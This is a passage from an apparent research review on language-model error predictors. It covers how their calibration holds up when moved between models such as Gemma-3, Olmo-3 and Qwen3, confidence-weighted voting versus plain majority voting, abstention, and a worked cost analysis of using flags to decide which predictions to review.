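| Gemma-3 | Olmo-3 | 0.343 | 0.097 | 0.837 | 0.870 |
| Gemma-3 | Qwen3 | 0.142 | 0.099 | 0.728 | 0.843 |
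| Olmo-3 | Gemma-3 | 0.264 | 0.148 | 0.813 | 0.819 |
| Olmo-3 | Qwen3 | 0.152 | 0.099 | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| Qwen3 | Gemma-3 | 0.189 | 0.148 | 0.806 | 0.819 |
| Qwen3 | Olmo-3 | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.864 | 0.870 |

In five of the six moves between models, the ranking of answers got only slightly worse. Calibration was much less reliable. With predictor weights from Gemma-3, the estimates for Olmo-3 were off by 34 percentage points on average, although they still ranked its answers well. Recalibrating on a modest number of labelled Olmo-3 answers would probably correct much of this error, but without any new labels, a developer wouldn't know that the predictor needed recalibrating.

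### Weighted votes

Althoubi tested whether weighting votes by error signals improves the choice among eight answers to the same question. After correction for multiple tests, none of the 280 combinations of method, model and dataset significantly improved on a plain majority vote. Six of the seven methods weighted the votes by a single signal, such as length or hedging, and the seventh combined the signals.

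The main reason is that the weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of the 65,576 cases. If six samples give 408 and two give 398, then 398 wins only if its samples have, on average, more than three times the weight of the other six. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B got fewer than half of its samples right on only 3.4% of MATH-500 problems, so a plain majority vote rarely needed correcting. On some of those problems every sample was wrong, so no weighting could help.

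Where the weighted and majority votes differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If the majority was right in the rest of those cases, weighting gained about 127 answers, or 0.2 percentage points. The individual tests had almost no chance of detecting so small a gain. The votes differed on fewer than four problems per combination on average, and even with no losses, a one-sided sign test would need at least 13 wins to remain significant after the correction. The results are therefore stronger evidence against large benefits from these weights than against small ones.

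A larger experiment, reported in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025), did find a small benefit. The researchers tested nine models from 2024 on about 17,000 questions. They asked each model whether each of its responses was correct, then used the probability of "yes" to weight that response's vote. With ten samples, weighting raised accuracy over plain voting by a relative 1.1% on average. For a model that is right 70% of the time, that is 0.8 percentage points, or about four questions on a benchmark the size of MATH-500. Plain voting needed 18.6 samples on average to match ten weighted ones, so weighting can save a lot of computation even when it adds little accuracy.

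Of the four confidence scores that Taubenfeld and colleagues tried as vote weights, a simple yes-or-no rating helped least, although it had the lowest calibration error. A weighted vote needs a score that separates right from wrong answers to the same question. When a right and a wrong answer to the same question were compared, the probability of "yes" was higher for the right one in 62.3% of pairs, compared with 52.2% for the yes-or-no rating. The model produces these scores after reading its own reasoning, and the study did not isolate what the reasoning text contributed.

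Both experiments concern vote weighting. They don't test whether a signal helps a system decide when to abstain or a person decide which answers to review. A signal that only identifies hard questions can be useful for those decisions, even though it can't change a vote.

Ye and Durrett tested abstention by having the system answer only the half of the questions that the error predictor rated most likely to be answered correctly. Adding LIME to the control raised the average F1 of those answers by 8.1 points on the adversarial questions, 1.5 on HotpotQA and 0.5 on TriviaQA. In these tests, the error predictor was trained on questions from the same collection as the test questions.

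### The cost of a review

Whether a flag changes a review decision depends on what reviews and errors cost. In the earlier example of 1,000 predictions with confidence 0.8, half of the 250 flagged predictions are wrong, as are a tenth of the other 750. Suppose a review costs 1 and always corrects an error, while an uncaught error costs 4. A review is then worthwhile if the risk of error is above 1/4.

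Without the flag, every prediction has a 20% risk of error, so the clinic reviews none and the 200 errors cost 800. With the flag, the clinic reviews the 250 flagged predictions at a cost of 250 and misses 75 errors among the rest, which cost 300. The total cost falls from 800 to 550.

| Cost of an error | Without the flag | Total cost | With the flag | Total cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
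| 1.5 | Review none | 300 | Review none | 300 | 0 |
| 4 | Review none | 800 | Review 250 | 550 | 250 |
| 5 | Review none or all | 1,000 | Review 250 | 625 | 375 |
| 8 | Review all | 1,000 | Review 250 | 850 | 150 |
| 20 | Review all | 1,000 | Review all | 1,000 | 0 |

The flag adds 0.120 bits in every row, but it saves money only when an error costs between 2 and 10 times as much as a review. At 1.5 times, even a 50% risk of error doesn't justify a review, while at 20 times, even a 10% risk does. The saving is largest at 5 times, where, without the flag, reviewing everything would cost the clinic the same as reviewing nothing.

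When an error costs four times as much as a review, the flag saves a quarter of the cost of a review per prediction, so it is worth using only if producing the explanations costs less than that. A few thousand extra runs of a small model may well cost less than a quarter of a radiologist's reading, but perhaps not less than a quick check by another program.

A flag can cost more than it saves when it is used on new data. Suppose that on a new hospital's X-rays, 24% of flagged predictions and about 19% of the others are wrong, while the overall error rate is still 20%. The flag still carries a little information, but flagged cases are no longer wrong often enough to justify a review. If the clinic keeps reviewing them, it pays 250 for the reviews and 560 for the 140 errors it misses. That totals 810, compared with 800 if it ignored the flag.

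Poor calibration can do the same damage even if the ranking stays perfect. If an error predictor puts every risk 34 percentage points too high, the flagged predictions appear to have an 84% risk and the others 44%. Both exceed the 25% threshold, so the clinic reviews all 1,000 predictions at a cost of 1,000. With a calibrated version, the cost would have been 550.

Even a large gain in AUROC may leave review impractical when errors are rare. On the synthetic logic problems of Zhao and colleagues, only 0.2% of reasoning steps were wrong. Their graph classifier had an AUROC of 0.76, well above the best baseline's 0.59, but to catch 95% of the wrong steps it had to flag 79% of the right ones. In 10,000 steps, that means about 7,900 false alarms for 19 errors caught. The best baseline would have raised about 8,800 false alarms at the same catch rate, so the graph classifier probably wouldn't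 make review practical for someone who lacked the resources to check that many steps.
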